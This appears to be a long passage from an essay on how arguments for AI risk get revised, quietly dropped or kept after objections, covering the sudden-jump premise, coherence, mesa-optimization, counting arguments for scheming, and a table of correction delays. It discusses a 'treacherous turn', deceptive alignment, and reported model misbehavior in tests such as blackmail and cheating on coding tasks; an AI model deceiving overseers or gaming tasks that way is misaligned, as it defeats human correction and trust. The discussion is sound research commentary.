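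Turner accepted some of the blame for the confusion, writing that an author has a responsibility to communicate clearly. In the version of the 2022 essay now on his website, he admits next to the reply about the blue wall that he had not understood what language models would already know when reinforcement learning began. The copy on the forum where most of the debate took place has the notes from 2022 and 2023 and the old reply, but not that admission.

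## How do arguments disappear without being refuted?

Arguments can disappear through silent drift, in which people turn to other arguments without saying that the old ones failed. A reader who compares two lists of arguments written five years apart can see that one argument has dropped out but not why. Turner, by contrast, put dated notes on his essay about reward, so readers can see what he changed and why.

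One well-documented example concerns how suddenly AI will improve. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski compared Nick Bostrom's arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014) with those people were making five years later.

### What the sudden jump supported

Bostrom's argument focuses on the alignment problem, assumes that superintelligent AI will probably arrive through a sudden jump in one system's abilities, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Adamczewski finds that three steps toward this conclusion depend on that jump. The first is that one AI system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to get its way against everyone else. The second is that people cannot solve the alignment problem by trial and error. The third is that a "treacherous turn" is likely, in which an AI that behaved well while it was weak turns on people once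 it is strong enough to win.

If AI improves gradually, the leading system will have rivals that are nearly as capable. Developers can learn from systems that fail without doing lasting harm. Some of those systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, and get caught. Anyone who no longer expects a sudden jump in capability but is still worried needs other support for the parts of the argument that relied on the jump.

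| Step that relied on the jump | What a gradual version needs in its place |
|---|---|
| One system outmatches everyone, including other AI systems | AI systems together outmatch people |
| Nobody gets to learn from failures | People see failures and still do not fix the cause |
| The first serious deception succeeds | Earlier, clumsier deceptions do not put people on guard |

### The worry without the jump

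Katja Grace and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that alignment is still a problem even if no single AI system ever leaps ahead, because human values could gradually lose their influence on the future if misaligned systems spread through the economy. Rohin Shah, summarizing Adamczewski's study, pointed out that Bostrom's argument needs a large gap between the best AI and the next best, whereas Christiano and Grace's argument needs one only between AI systems and people. For example, if ten equally capable AI systems run most of the economy, people may be unable to overrule any of them, even though none can defeat the other nine.

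It was harder to explain why nobody would fix the problem early. Shah thought misalignment might be difficult to fix even after people noticed it, and that a weak system might be "aligned enough" to be worth using anyway. For example, a firm might keep a sales program that exaggerates because it brings in customers. Another commenter imagined years or decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. The commenter was fairly sure progress spread over 200 years would be slow enough, but less sure about anything faster.

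These stories about how people might behave are believable, but they give much weaker support than the claim that nobody gets a second try does. Shah himself expected people to cope, mostly out of general faith in humanity. He added that nobody had a good explanation of why the problem would not arise or how people would fix it.

Other writers moved away from alignment altogether. They worried that people would misuse AI, that AI would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would wear away what people value. Adamczewski found that these arguments do not depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but that the harms they describe are rarely existential. Shah asked why these arguments were reasons to worry about AI in particular and not about any important technology.

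The conclusion had weakened along with the premises. Bostrom had argued that existential catastrophe was likely, while Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether to call their scenario "existential". People who gave up Bostrom's argument for theirs should have become less confident of catastrophe, unless they had other reasons to expect it. It was hard to check whether they had, because it was often unclear which argument motivated whom. The newer arguments also tended to be less detailed than the older ones.

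Commenters thought the history was messier. One noted that an early worry, whether a machine's values would stay the same as it modified itself, has nothing to do with a sudden jump, while the newer worry about arms races assumes that a jump would reward whoever moves first. Another believed that many people had taken the jump seriously while thinking it less than 50% likely. Someone who gives a jump a 20% chance, and expects it to end in catastrophe half the time, already has a 10% chance of catastrophe to worry about. Because they never claimed the jump was probable, they have nothing to retract if others come to doubt it.

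### Garfinkel's examination of the classic arguments

A year later Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, re-examined the classic arguments in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). He had found the arguments convincing when he first met them, but he now doubted that one system's abilities would leap ahead. AI had been taking over human tasks a few at a time, he said, so the first system able to do everything a person can do might arrive in a world already full of machines that outperform people at most things.

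In that world, he expected people to see mild versions of each safety problem before they saw extreme ones. He compared this to climate change. People have not dealt with it adequately, but they are much better off knowing it is coming than if they woke up one morning to a different climate.

Garfinkel also distrusted reasoning about what most possible designs would be like. For example, most possible airplanes have at least one window open. A plane with 100 windows has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible arrangements of open and shut windows, and only one has them all shut. Engineers build that one because passengers need it. Belrose and Pope later attacked the same weakness in the counting argument for scheming.

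He also questioned how much it matters that human preferences are hard to state precisely. People can't write down exact rules for recognizing a face or flying a helicopter, yet machines have learned to do both from examples. He asked why preferences should be different.

Garfinkel did not agree much with the arguments that people had worked out in detail, and the ones he found more plausible rested on "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". If the whole case depended on those posts, he would not have felt comfortable telling people to change careers or donors to give millions of dollars, as was already happening. He still supported expanding the field, since some of the concerns were plausible and few people were working on them. He objected that people had acted on a detailed argument whose replacement had only been sketched.

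### Had people changed their minds?

Richard Ngo published his own list of arguments for working on AI safety before Adamczewski's study appeared. He wrote that the growing number of arguments counted against their quality. When people keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change, they may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe.

A commenter who had taken part in the early discussions thought this was unfair to the founders, because many of the supposedly new arguments were old ones that nobody had written up clearly. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which a machine would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The commenter took this as proof that early writers already worried about flaws in human judgement, and said some of them had also feared competition between many AI systems.

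Ngo apologized for how his remark had come across and listed the shifts he had in mind. People talked less about AI that improves itself and more about what happens as hardware scales up. They worried more about getting the intended goal into a machine, took more interest in making existing methods safe, and had criticized the coherence arguments. He offered three possible explanations:

- Newcomers joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own.
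- Some of the original proponents changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the original proponents, or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so only the emphasis had changed.

Ngo doubted that any one of these explained all the shifts. He thought that newcomers' disagreement and changed minds would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. The commenter replied, correctly, that even an important field would have some of both. They are still evidence against a field if they are more common in fields that rest on a mistake. Suppose a well-founded field has a 60% chance of shifting this much and a badly founded one has an 80% chance. Someone who began 50% confident that the field was well founded should then lower their confidence to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. Ngo's own adjustment was similarly modest. He said the shifts might lower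 his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

Another participant explained why talk of self-improvement had faded. People who think that taking over the world requires 500 mental abilities can hardly imagine engineers building them all, so they suppose that an AI will build most of them itself. But if five are enough, engineers can build them all directly. As AI succeeded at more tasks, people no longer needed self-improvement to explain how a dangerous machine could exist.

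Successes in ordinary AI research are a good reason to drop the premise of rapid self-improvement without refuting it, but they don't explain why people would have no time to learn from their mistakes, as that premise did. If anything, they show that people will have many intermediate systems to study.

### What had anyone claimed about human values?

People can also disagree about whether an argument was ever made. By 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was giving sensible answers to everyday moral questions. Some people thought this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger answered that they had never expected machines to have trouble understanding human values, and that the hard part was getting a machine to care about those values.

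Matthew Barnett tried to settle the matter from the old texts in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, but he distinguished understanding values from specifying them. A machine that understands what people value might lie about it or stay silent. Specifying human values means having an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. Barnett claimed that MIRI had thought it would be hard to build a function that judges outcomes about as well as an average person, and separately hard to make an AI act on it. Since people could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, the specification problem looked easier than MIRI had suggested.

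Several of the texts support him. In an essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to save their mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its center. The wish comes true in a way that hurts her, because it left out her health. Yudkowsky describes what is missing as "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like ordinary human judgement. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that the instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

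Other texts support MIRI. Its 2017 technical agenda says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them, and the abstract of Soares's paper on value learning makes the same point. The agenda does call it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions by hand, but it recommends that machines learn values from examples instead, as they learn to recognize cats. GPT-4 learned to answer moral questions in roughly this way.

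Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because it made the right goal a smaller target, and so harder to get into a machine's preferences. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful parts but bring the machine no closer to working. Barnett answered that he had explicitly rejected the position Yudkowsky was arguing against.

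Barnett accepted a bystander's summary of his argument as reasonably accurate: if complexity is a problem because it makes the target small, a short program, "ask GPT what is good", now points to roughly the right target. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it helps with alignment. Others called this a bad analogy because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and lacks its knowledge of the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the machine. The short program still doesn't make the machine act on the answer, and Barnett never claimed that it did.

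Soares had trouble understanding Barnett's argument, but after several attempts he restated it in a way that Barnett confirmed was close. He replied that the hard part of specifying values had always been finding something that stays good when a very powerful machine pursues it as hard as it can, not working out whom to call when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. Barnett asked for an example of moral reasoning that people can do but models would not manage by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that upcoming models trained only on text from before 1991 would not come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition, though he considered this only loosely related to the ability in question.

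Another commenter thought that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what they would want after an ideal process of reflection. A passage on the reference site Arbital fits MIRI's meaning, since the function it specifies takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns true value "in all its glory", and GPT-4 is nothing like that. But many readers learned what the problem was from the stories about the mother and the cauldron, which anyone with ordinary common sense can follow.

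The texts therefore show that MIRI did not expect AI to misunderstand people, but Barnett never claimed otherwise. They support his claim that MIRI presented specification as a serious difficulty in its own right. They are mixed on how good a specification had to be, so they don't settle how much GPT-4 should have changed anyone's mind.

Barnett also suggested, in a footnote, that MIRI had expected machines to master language only just before they became superintelligent, when it would be too late to ask them for help. When somebody wrote in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Bensinger conceded part of Barnett's point, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early, and that this was "an update to some of our models of AI". The assumption about timing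 has failed, and without it the cauldron story seems less alarming.

Soares and Yudkowsky also helped explain how readers got the wrong impression. Soares said he usually began by explaining how fragile human values are, because most audiences need that step first, and came to other difficulties later. Yudkowsky said MIRI had not worded its explanations to prevent misreadings that became tempting only after GPT-4. When the introductory example stopped working, experts could rely on the rest of the argument, but many readers had learned only the example.

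### Karnofsky's public change of mind

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. His main argument was that MIRI assumed future AIs would be "agents" when they might be "tools". For example, a tool would show a driver the best route, while an agent would drive the car. Karnofsky also noted that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views. He guessed that experts had a strong counterargument they hadn't bothered to write down, probably about the distinction between tools and agents.

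Four years later, Karnofsky was helping to decide how the Open Philanthropy Project would spend its money, and he thought the risk was real. He announced the change on September 6 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and explained it step by step in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. He learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing the questions. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it because its arguments were much like MIRI's. Instead it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment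 problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. By early 2015, after a conference on the subject, he had decided that there was no strong hidden counterargument.

He also had technical reasons. The success of reinforcement learning suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. He had expected people to be able to understand how a system reaches its answers, but deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made that look much harder. He still thought tools had some potential.

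Karnofsky lost confidence in the argument about tools partly because experts did not use it, although nobody had refuted it by reasoning. Arguments can also fade for that reason without anyone saying so. But Karnofsky wrote his reasons down separately, so a reader who thinks the experts' silence proves little can judge the technical reasons alone. He also said he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an idea, and would spend more time investigating ideas that sound strange but could be very important.

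### Why people rarely announce a change

A field's arguments can change without anyone changing their mind. One reader of Adamczewski's study remarked that some people in 2010 must already have thought misuse was the main danger from AI. The community had grown to include them without their having converted anyone.

New technology or a new name can also make an argument disappear without anyone having to decide whether it was wrong. Writers naturally illustrate an old conclusion with whatever machines exist at the time. The term "goal misgeneralization" dropped the internal search that defined a mesa-optimizer.

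People who notice a change in an argument may discuss it in private. A commenter on Adamczewski's study guessed that it had circulated as a shared document before publication, and felt discouraged from replying because others had probably already made the same points. By then Adamczewski had moved to a new job and seemed unlikely to take part in a public discussion.

People also gain little by retracting an argument. If changed minds count against a field, as Ngo thought, then anyone who admits to changing theirs gives critics some evidence. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant who doubted the traditional sources of AI risk described this as optimism. Someone asked them to use the word more carefully, in case decision makers thought the whole problem was easy. The request was reasonable, and the participant added a note to explain. But the exchange also shows how someone who says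 they no longer believe an argument can end up having to reassure people that the danger is still real.

One benefit of drift is that researchers can stop using a weak premise without a long fight over who was wrong. In the same LessWrong discussion, another participant argued that discarded ideas can be necessary steps. People may have had to take utility functions seriously before they could see what was wrong with them.

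When an argument disappears without being refuted, people may keep arguing with views that others no longer hold. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed it critically. Bensinger responded with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill then listed several positions that Bensinger had wrongly attributed to him, such as wanting governments to sit back and opposing the monitoring of computing power. Bensinger blamed the review's vagueness, but admitted that he still partly associated MacAskill with the MacAskill of earlier years, who worried less about near-term catastrophes.

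Money and policy can also keep following an argument that people have stopped defending. Garfinkel's worry about donations was of this kind.

### Has the sudden jump returned?

The jump to superhuman AI was already in dispute again when that book appeared. Clara Collier's review of the book, *More Was Possible* (2025), called a rapid jump a key part of MIRI's earlier case and complained that the book gives it only two sentences in the introduction. The book still says that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier thought this claim made sense only if present systems were too different from superintelligence for people to learn anything from them. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, denied that his arguments depend on a rapid jump.

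Collier also objected that the conclusion had stayed the same while its premises changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky imagined that programmers would write AI by hand, and expected its values to warp as it rapidly improved itself. The book says that AI will have alien values because developers grow it through training rather than writing it by hand. A defender replied that the older problem remained and that training added another. The defender also held that the conclusion had changed, because the success of deep learning made Yudkowsky more pessimistic.

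In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms answered that the book's central argument does not depend on explosive self-improvement. The book's fictional scenario deliberately uses AI systems that cannot improve themselves much until people have lost control. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers may know a lot about spacecraft, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid because failure would kill everyone. By the same reasoning, current AI research is useful but insufficient.

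Collier conceded that the review had used the most extreme formulation and that it was not accurate. Collier instead defended the narrower claim that the book's argument that present methods will certainly fail requires a large break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. Collier would have agreed with the title if it had said only that the chance of disaster was unacceptably high.

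This narrowing improved the argument. Harms is right that people might face the final test only once, even if AI improves gradually. But they may have had a lot of practice by then, and nobody can be certain they will fail without knowing how much they learned from it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, another review, found a related inconsistency in the book. The book often says that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but it also often states or implies this without that condition.

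Developers now use AI for a growing share of AI research, so rapid self-improvement no longer depends on an imagined future machine. In theory, the most extreme version would reach unlimited ability by a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It can happen only if the time each generation of AI needs to produce the next rapidly approaches zero.

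Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, and the first takes 12 months to build. If every generation takes 12 months, ability grows exponentially. If each takes half as long as the one before, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months,

so after two years there would have been infinitely many doublings. But if the generations take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n, the total has no upper limit. The tenth generation arrives after about 35 months and the hundredth after about 62. This is faster than exponential growth, yet ability is finite on every date. Ord says that researchers have neglected growth of this kind. Real generations also include training runs and experiments that take time, which makes the two-year version hard to believe.

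MacAskill expects a milder explosion. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, developers will make three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He gives much larger explosions a 10–20% chance and says he could easily change his mind.

Even the milder forecast would restore some of the support that Bostrom's argument lost. If developers make four years of progress in one, a company with a six-month lead is ahead by two years of work at today's pace. Its rivals would have the same tools, however, so this is still much less than a decisive advantage. Progress that now takes a year would take three months, so researchers could still learn by trial and error only if they found and fixed problems about four times as fast.

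## How long does correction take, and do rebutted arguments stop being used?

When people quietly stop using an argument, there is no date on which anyone showed that it had failed. For the five arguments that drew named objections, the dates show how long critics took to object, how long defenders took to respond, and whether people kept using the argument afterwards.

In this table, the figures in parentheses are gaps in months. In the objection column, the gap runs from the first statement, and in the last two columns it runs from the objection. Where a source gives only a year, the gap is a range. An unqualified use relies on the argument without mentioning the objection or supplying a repair.

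| Argument | First full statement | First substantial objection | First concession or restatement | Latest unqualified use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2017 | Dec 3, 2018 (11–23) | Mar 25, 2021, by another writer (28) | Aug 2026, in the unchanged original (92) |
| Mesa-optimization | May 31, 2019 | Later in 2019 (0–7) | In reply to the objection (probably under 1) | Nov 2025 or later (at least 71) |
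| Counting | Aug 2022 | Feb 27, 2024 (18) | In reply to the objection (probably under 1) | By Nov 2025, on one reading (21) |
| Power-seeking theorems | 2020 or earlier | 2020 (unknown) | 2021 (0–23) | No clear case |
| Reward as goal | 2014 | 2022 (84–108) | None by the original author | By Mar 2024 (14–26) |

The coherence row starts with *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which Yudkowsky marked as written in 2017. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, a list of posts on the subject, dates Shah's objection to December 2018 and Yudkowsky's repost of the essay on LessWrong to five months later. The restatement is Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts, which presents coherence as a pressure rather than a requirement.

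Hubinger and colleagues posted the introduction to their theory of mesa-optimization five days before they submitted the paper, and within the year Matthew Barnett objected that humans do not fit its definition. The latest full-length use of the theory is Astral Codex Ten's explanation in April 2022. A shorter use, which lists "inner optimizers" among the dangers of AI and gives humans as the example, appears in a comment under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay Barnett wrote with Erdil and Besiroglu six years after his objection.

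The counting row runs from Hubinger's talk to Belrose and Pope's essay for AI Optimists. For the power-seeking theorems, the objections are Ofer's comments on early versions of the paper, and the restatement is the published version. The last row begins with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the objection is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. The latest use of the argument is the talk by Yoshua Bengio that Turner described in March 2024, although Bengio may have meant something weaker.

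At least three of the five arguments met a serious objection within two years. The one slow case came from a book. The others appeared on forums, or their authors discussed them there, so readers could reply directly. This may explain the difference, but five cases are far too few to show it.

### Choices that change the gaps

The measured delay depends heavily on when an argument is taken to have begun. *There are no coherence theorems*, which Thornley published on February 20, 2023, traces the claim about dominated strategies to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and objects that the error went uncorrected for more than a decade. Measured from 2007 to Thornley's publication, the delay is over 15 years, compared with the one or two years in the table.

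Shah disputed this history because he thought he had already made Thornley's point about completeness in 2018, when he wrote that nothing guarantees that an AI has preferences at all. If so, the correction came 51 months earlier than Thornley supposed. But Thornley's appendix of texts that contain the error includes a passage from Shah's 2018 essay, which says that anyone who departs from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy". Shah had attacked one step of the argument while repeating another that Thornley would later reject. Even as a summary, the passage omitted the theorems' assumption that preferences are complete, so the later date is the better one for the correction of that error.

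Mesa-optimization has an even longer prehistory. LessWrong's *Mesa Optimization* mentions an Arbital page on "optimization daemons", probably from 2016, and a similar idea in a message that Wei Dai sent to a mailing list on December 31, 2003. But Barnett objected to the 2019 definition, so the count should start in 2019. The start date for the counting argument is harder to choose, because Hubinger and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that most objectives that fit the training data would be the wrong ones. Counting from then, an objection took 57 months to appear instead of 18.

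The table treats forum comments as objections because they can lead an author to revise a paper, as Ofer's comments on the power-seeking theorems did when Turner answered them and changed the text. Without comments, the table might misleadingly show David Thorstad's 2024 paper, published at least three years after Ofer's comments, as the first substantial objection to the theorems. It would also omit two of the quickest concessions. Vladimir Mikulik gave up part of the mesa-optimization theory in a comment, and Hubinger agreed in another that counting functions does not work.

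It is also unclear whether an attack on a conclusion counts as an objection to the argument for it. Wheaton concluded in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that deceptive alignment was very unlikely, assuming that developers would train powerful AI with human feedback on varied tasks. Counting cases like this one could move the date of the first objection to before February 2024. The table leaves this one out because someone can reject a conclusion without finding the fault in any particular argument for it.

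Deciding what counts as a concession is also difficult. The concession on mesa-optimization came from Mikulik, one of five authors. If only the first author's view counts, the concession moves to late 2021, when Hubinger said that the 2019 terms were not general enough, and the gap grows from perhaps a few weeks to about two years. Hubinger also said that he had always meant to count parameter settings. If we accept this, his reply on counting was a clarification, and that row has no concession.

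Authors who quickly concede a point in a comment may never revise the original text. Hubinger and colleagues last revised their paper on December 1, 2021, about two years after Mikulik's reply, and its abstract still presents the subject as what happens when a trained model "is itself an optimizer". Critics have sometimes been readier to add doubts to their own posts. Two months after Shah's objection, Richard Ngo judged it broadly correct in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He later added a two-sentence note at the top saying that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the main point.

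### What the table leaves out

A table like this can include only famous arguments with known objections, so it probably makes correction look faster than it is. Suppose ten published arguments each contain an error. Critics find five after one year, and nobody has found the other five after ten years. A table of known corrections would show an average delay of one year, but the true average is at least five and a half years. Obscure arguments may take even longer to correct, because fewer people read them closely enough to object.

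The last column has the opposite weakness. A more thorough search could only move the latest known use later, and one late use doesn't show how common the argument still is. The objections also differ in age. Belrose and Pope's essay, for example, is less than three years old, so the argument it disputes could not yet have a use 92 months after the objection. We therefore can't use the column to determine which argument people are slowest to abandon.

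### "Many ways to perform well in training"

The entry for the counting argument depends on how one reads the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. One question there is why an AI would steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward, and the answer is headed "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

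On its own, this sentence is true, and Belrose and Pope did not refute it. It means only that good performance does not determine a model's goal, and it leaves open how likely each goal is. The agent that learned to gather keys when its developers wanted it to open chests is an example, because gathering keys also worked well in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in another passage, where they write that many goals could lead an AI to enjoy acting nice, and that most of these would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard enough. The book itself calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours. Belrose and Pope attacked this kind of inference, from a claim about most possible goals to a claim about what is likely.

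Barnett and his co-authors answered with a parody in which a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain this, including a plan to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous. But nobody would conclude from this that the cookies are probably poisoned.

The parody works against the word "most", but Yudkowsky and Soares also say in the passage that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Nobody trained the coworker that way, and we know a lot about why people bring food to work. For AI, the two sides disagree about that background knowledge. Barnett and colleagues reply that the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of hidden malice. Their reply depends on their own view of what is likely before any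 evidence comes in, as did Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1%.

In a forum exchange about the heading, one critic took it to be the argument that Belrose and Pope had attacked. The critic argued that if having many ways to do well meant developers never get what they train for, image classifiers and speech synthesizers should not work either. Language models also follow instructions even in languages that were missing from their instruction training. The critic added that placing a few coins at random had largely stopped the agent from running past them, even though a huge number of strange policies would also have fitted those levels. This critic was not optimistic about AI, and wanted better arguments for persuading people not to build superintelligence.

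A defender answered that nobody serious relies on giving every goal the same probability. In the defender's version of the argument, goals that people would not want still far outweigh goals they would want under any reasonable weighting, including weightings that try to model what neural networks tend to learn. The critic asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out everything that deep learning already does well, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

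The defender's version repairs the argument, and a similar version predates the book, since Hubinger counted in bits in 2022. But the passage about role-playing gives no weighting, and the defender asserted the result without calculating it. Someone who reads only the online answer sees the old wording, so the table lists that answer as an unqualified use. Readers who think Yudkowsky and Soares plainly intended the repaired version can remove the entry.

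They also offer evidence that does not depend on counting, so a successful attack on counting would not affect it. In their online material, they list six kinds of misbehavior by real models, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, and say that a theory of alien drives predicts them. Barnett and colleagues object that humans do all of these things too, and that the misbehavior is rare.

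### Skeptics, optimists and the uncorrected correction

Some people who worry about AI argue by counting possibilities. *Counting Arguments and AI* finds the same reasoning in a 2024 paper by van Rooij and coauthors, who claim to have proved that no method of learning from data can feasibly achieve human-like intelligence. Their argument starts from the roughly 10^270 situations possible in even a fifteen-minute conversation, of which no training set could cover more than a tiny share.

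*Counting Arguments and AI* replies that the problems people want to solve are not random. They resemble one another, so a method that works on one often works on others. The network that learned addition from a tiny share of the possible problems is an example. The 2024 paper's conclusion is reassuring to anyone who fears superintelligence and the one about schemers is alarming, but both arguments treat the number of possibilities as a measure of how hard it is to reach the right one.

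Some recent counting arguments are much more careful. In May 2026, the commenter williawa used the count only as a starting point, putting the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at around 1 in 10^9999. Williawa thought training on human text might raise this to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%, but said these were just the first numbers that came to mind.

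People can also keep citing a correction without the qualifications its author later added. Turner added a note in September 2023 limiting his essay on reward to one family of training methods. In a later exchange, someone cited the essay to show that it is technically incorrect to call reward the target "in humans and other intelligences", without mentioning the limit. Another writer replied that the essay covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems, and that reward is the target for humans and language models. This reply restated the view that Turner had attacked, without distinguishing a signal used in training from a goal.

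### What happens after a failed replication or a retraction

Researchers have measured how corrections affect citations in experimental science. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, studied 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose findings other teams had tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Because citations change as articles age, he compared articles whose results were not reproduced with articles whose results were. Failed replications lowered citations by an estimated 5% to 9%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication.

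These were single replications, and a reader might reasonably have doubted some of them. *Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result* (Hardwicke et al., 2021) examined four psychological findings that large multi-laboratory projects had contradicted. Favorable citations fell slightly afterward, and unfavorable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited the original findings did not mention the replications. Of the articles that mentioned a replication and still cited the original finding favorably, only about half defended the finding.

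Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws an article, has a much larger effect. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, compared biomedical articles retracted between 1972 and 2006 with similar articles that were not, and found that retraction cut an article's yearly citations by about 65%. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages that cited a biomedical paper after its retraction, and found that only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction.

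### Why a conceptual rebuttal may do less

When a journal retracts an article, readers can know it has been withdrawn without understanding the error. But no editor can withdraw the claim that capable agents maximize expected utility, so readers have to judge the objection for themselves, and the author can leave the original unchanged.

In disputes over AI alignment, people often disagree about which claim an objection refutes, whereas both teams in a replication can name the experiment and the result. Hubinger said that he had never counted functions, and Yudkowsky said that Shah had missed what the coherence argument was about. Such replies can be sincere and are sometimes right, so continued use of an argument does not prove that the correction failed.

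Broad names make this worse. In the 2026 debate over Shah's objection, one participant argued that "coherence arguments" is the best available name for a wide class of arguments, many of which imply goal-directed behavior, and accused critics of defining the term narrowly in order to refute it. Another answered that the term had always referred to reasoning about consistent preferences and had never included predictions about how developers will train AI. If the name covers both, a writer can cite "coherence arguments" without saying whether they are relying on a theorem or a prediction.

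People also repeat arguments without citing anyone, and a study of citations would miss these uses. For example, a speaker might say in passing that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

Forums can put an objection next to the argument it targets, which gives them one advantage over journals. Yudkowsky's essay and Thornley's reply are the first two entries on LessWrong's list of posts about coherence, and each has 155 points from readers' votes. Few failed replications are as easy to find. But visibility was not enough to get Shah's objection accepted. A year after publishing it, he wrote that he had expected the point to be obvious once someone made it, and that he did not think the community believed it yet.

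## Who has the time and skill to check these arguments?

Readers could easily find Shah's objection to the coherence argument, but they still had to work out whether it succeeded. That takes time, and for most arguments about alignment it also takes knowledge from more than one field.

### How many people could do it?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, up from about 300 in 2022. Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work has the equivalent of about 500 more.

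Few of the 600 do conceptual work as their main job. Twelve (2%) work at organizations that the analysis lists under theoretical safety research or "agent foundations", the study of what agency, goals and optimization are. MIRI would once have added ten more, but its technical work closed in 2024, according to the analysis, which now counts five people there under advocacy.

These numbers are rough. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organization. A commenter noticed that the author had revised the estimates for past years upward each time, and suggested that the true current total might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people.

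Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research topic, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each. The review's estimates for the theoretical topics total 14 to 73 people, though this leaves out agent foundations, for which it gives no figure, and may count some people twice. It estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behavior through further training and similar methods. The topic closest to the disputes about coherence and power-seeking is the use of formal models to predict how future systems will behave. The review estimates that 1 to 10 people work on this, and names Thornley, Wentworth and Lorell among them.

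Neither count includes everyone who could check a conceptual argument. According to the review, Hubinger and Carlsmith are at Anthropic, and Shah and Turner are at Google DeepMind, but the headcount does not include either company's safety staff among its theorists. More than 12 people are therefore able to check these arguments, though many of them have other jobs to do.

They also need the right knowledge. Thornley's objection to the coherence argument depends on the completeness axiom, which decision theorists know well but machine learning researchers rarely need. Hubinger and Belrose's exchange about counting drew on the philosophy of probability, the lengths of computer programs and the parameters of neural networks. Turner's claim about reward depends on how particular training algorithms work, and Olli Järviniemi withdrew a favorable review of it partly because of insecurity about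 those details. Neither count records who knows what, so we can't use them to work out how many people could follow all three disputes.

### What checking costs

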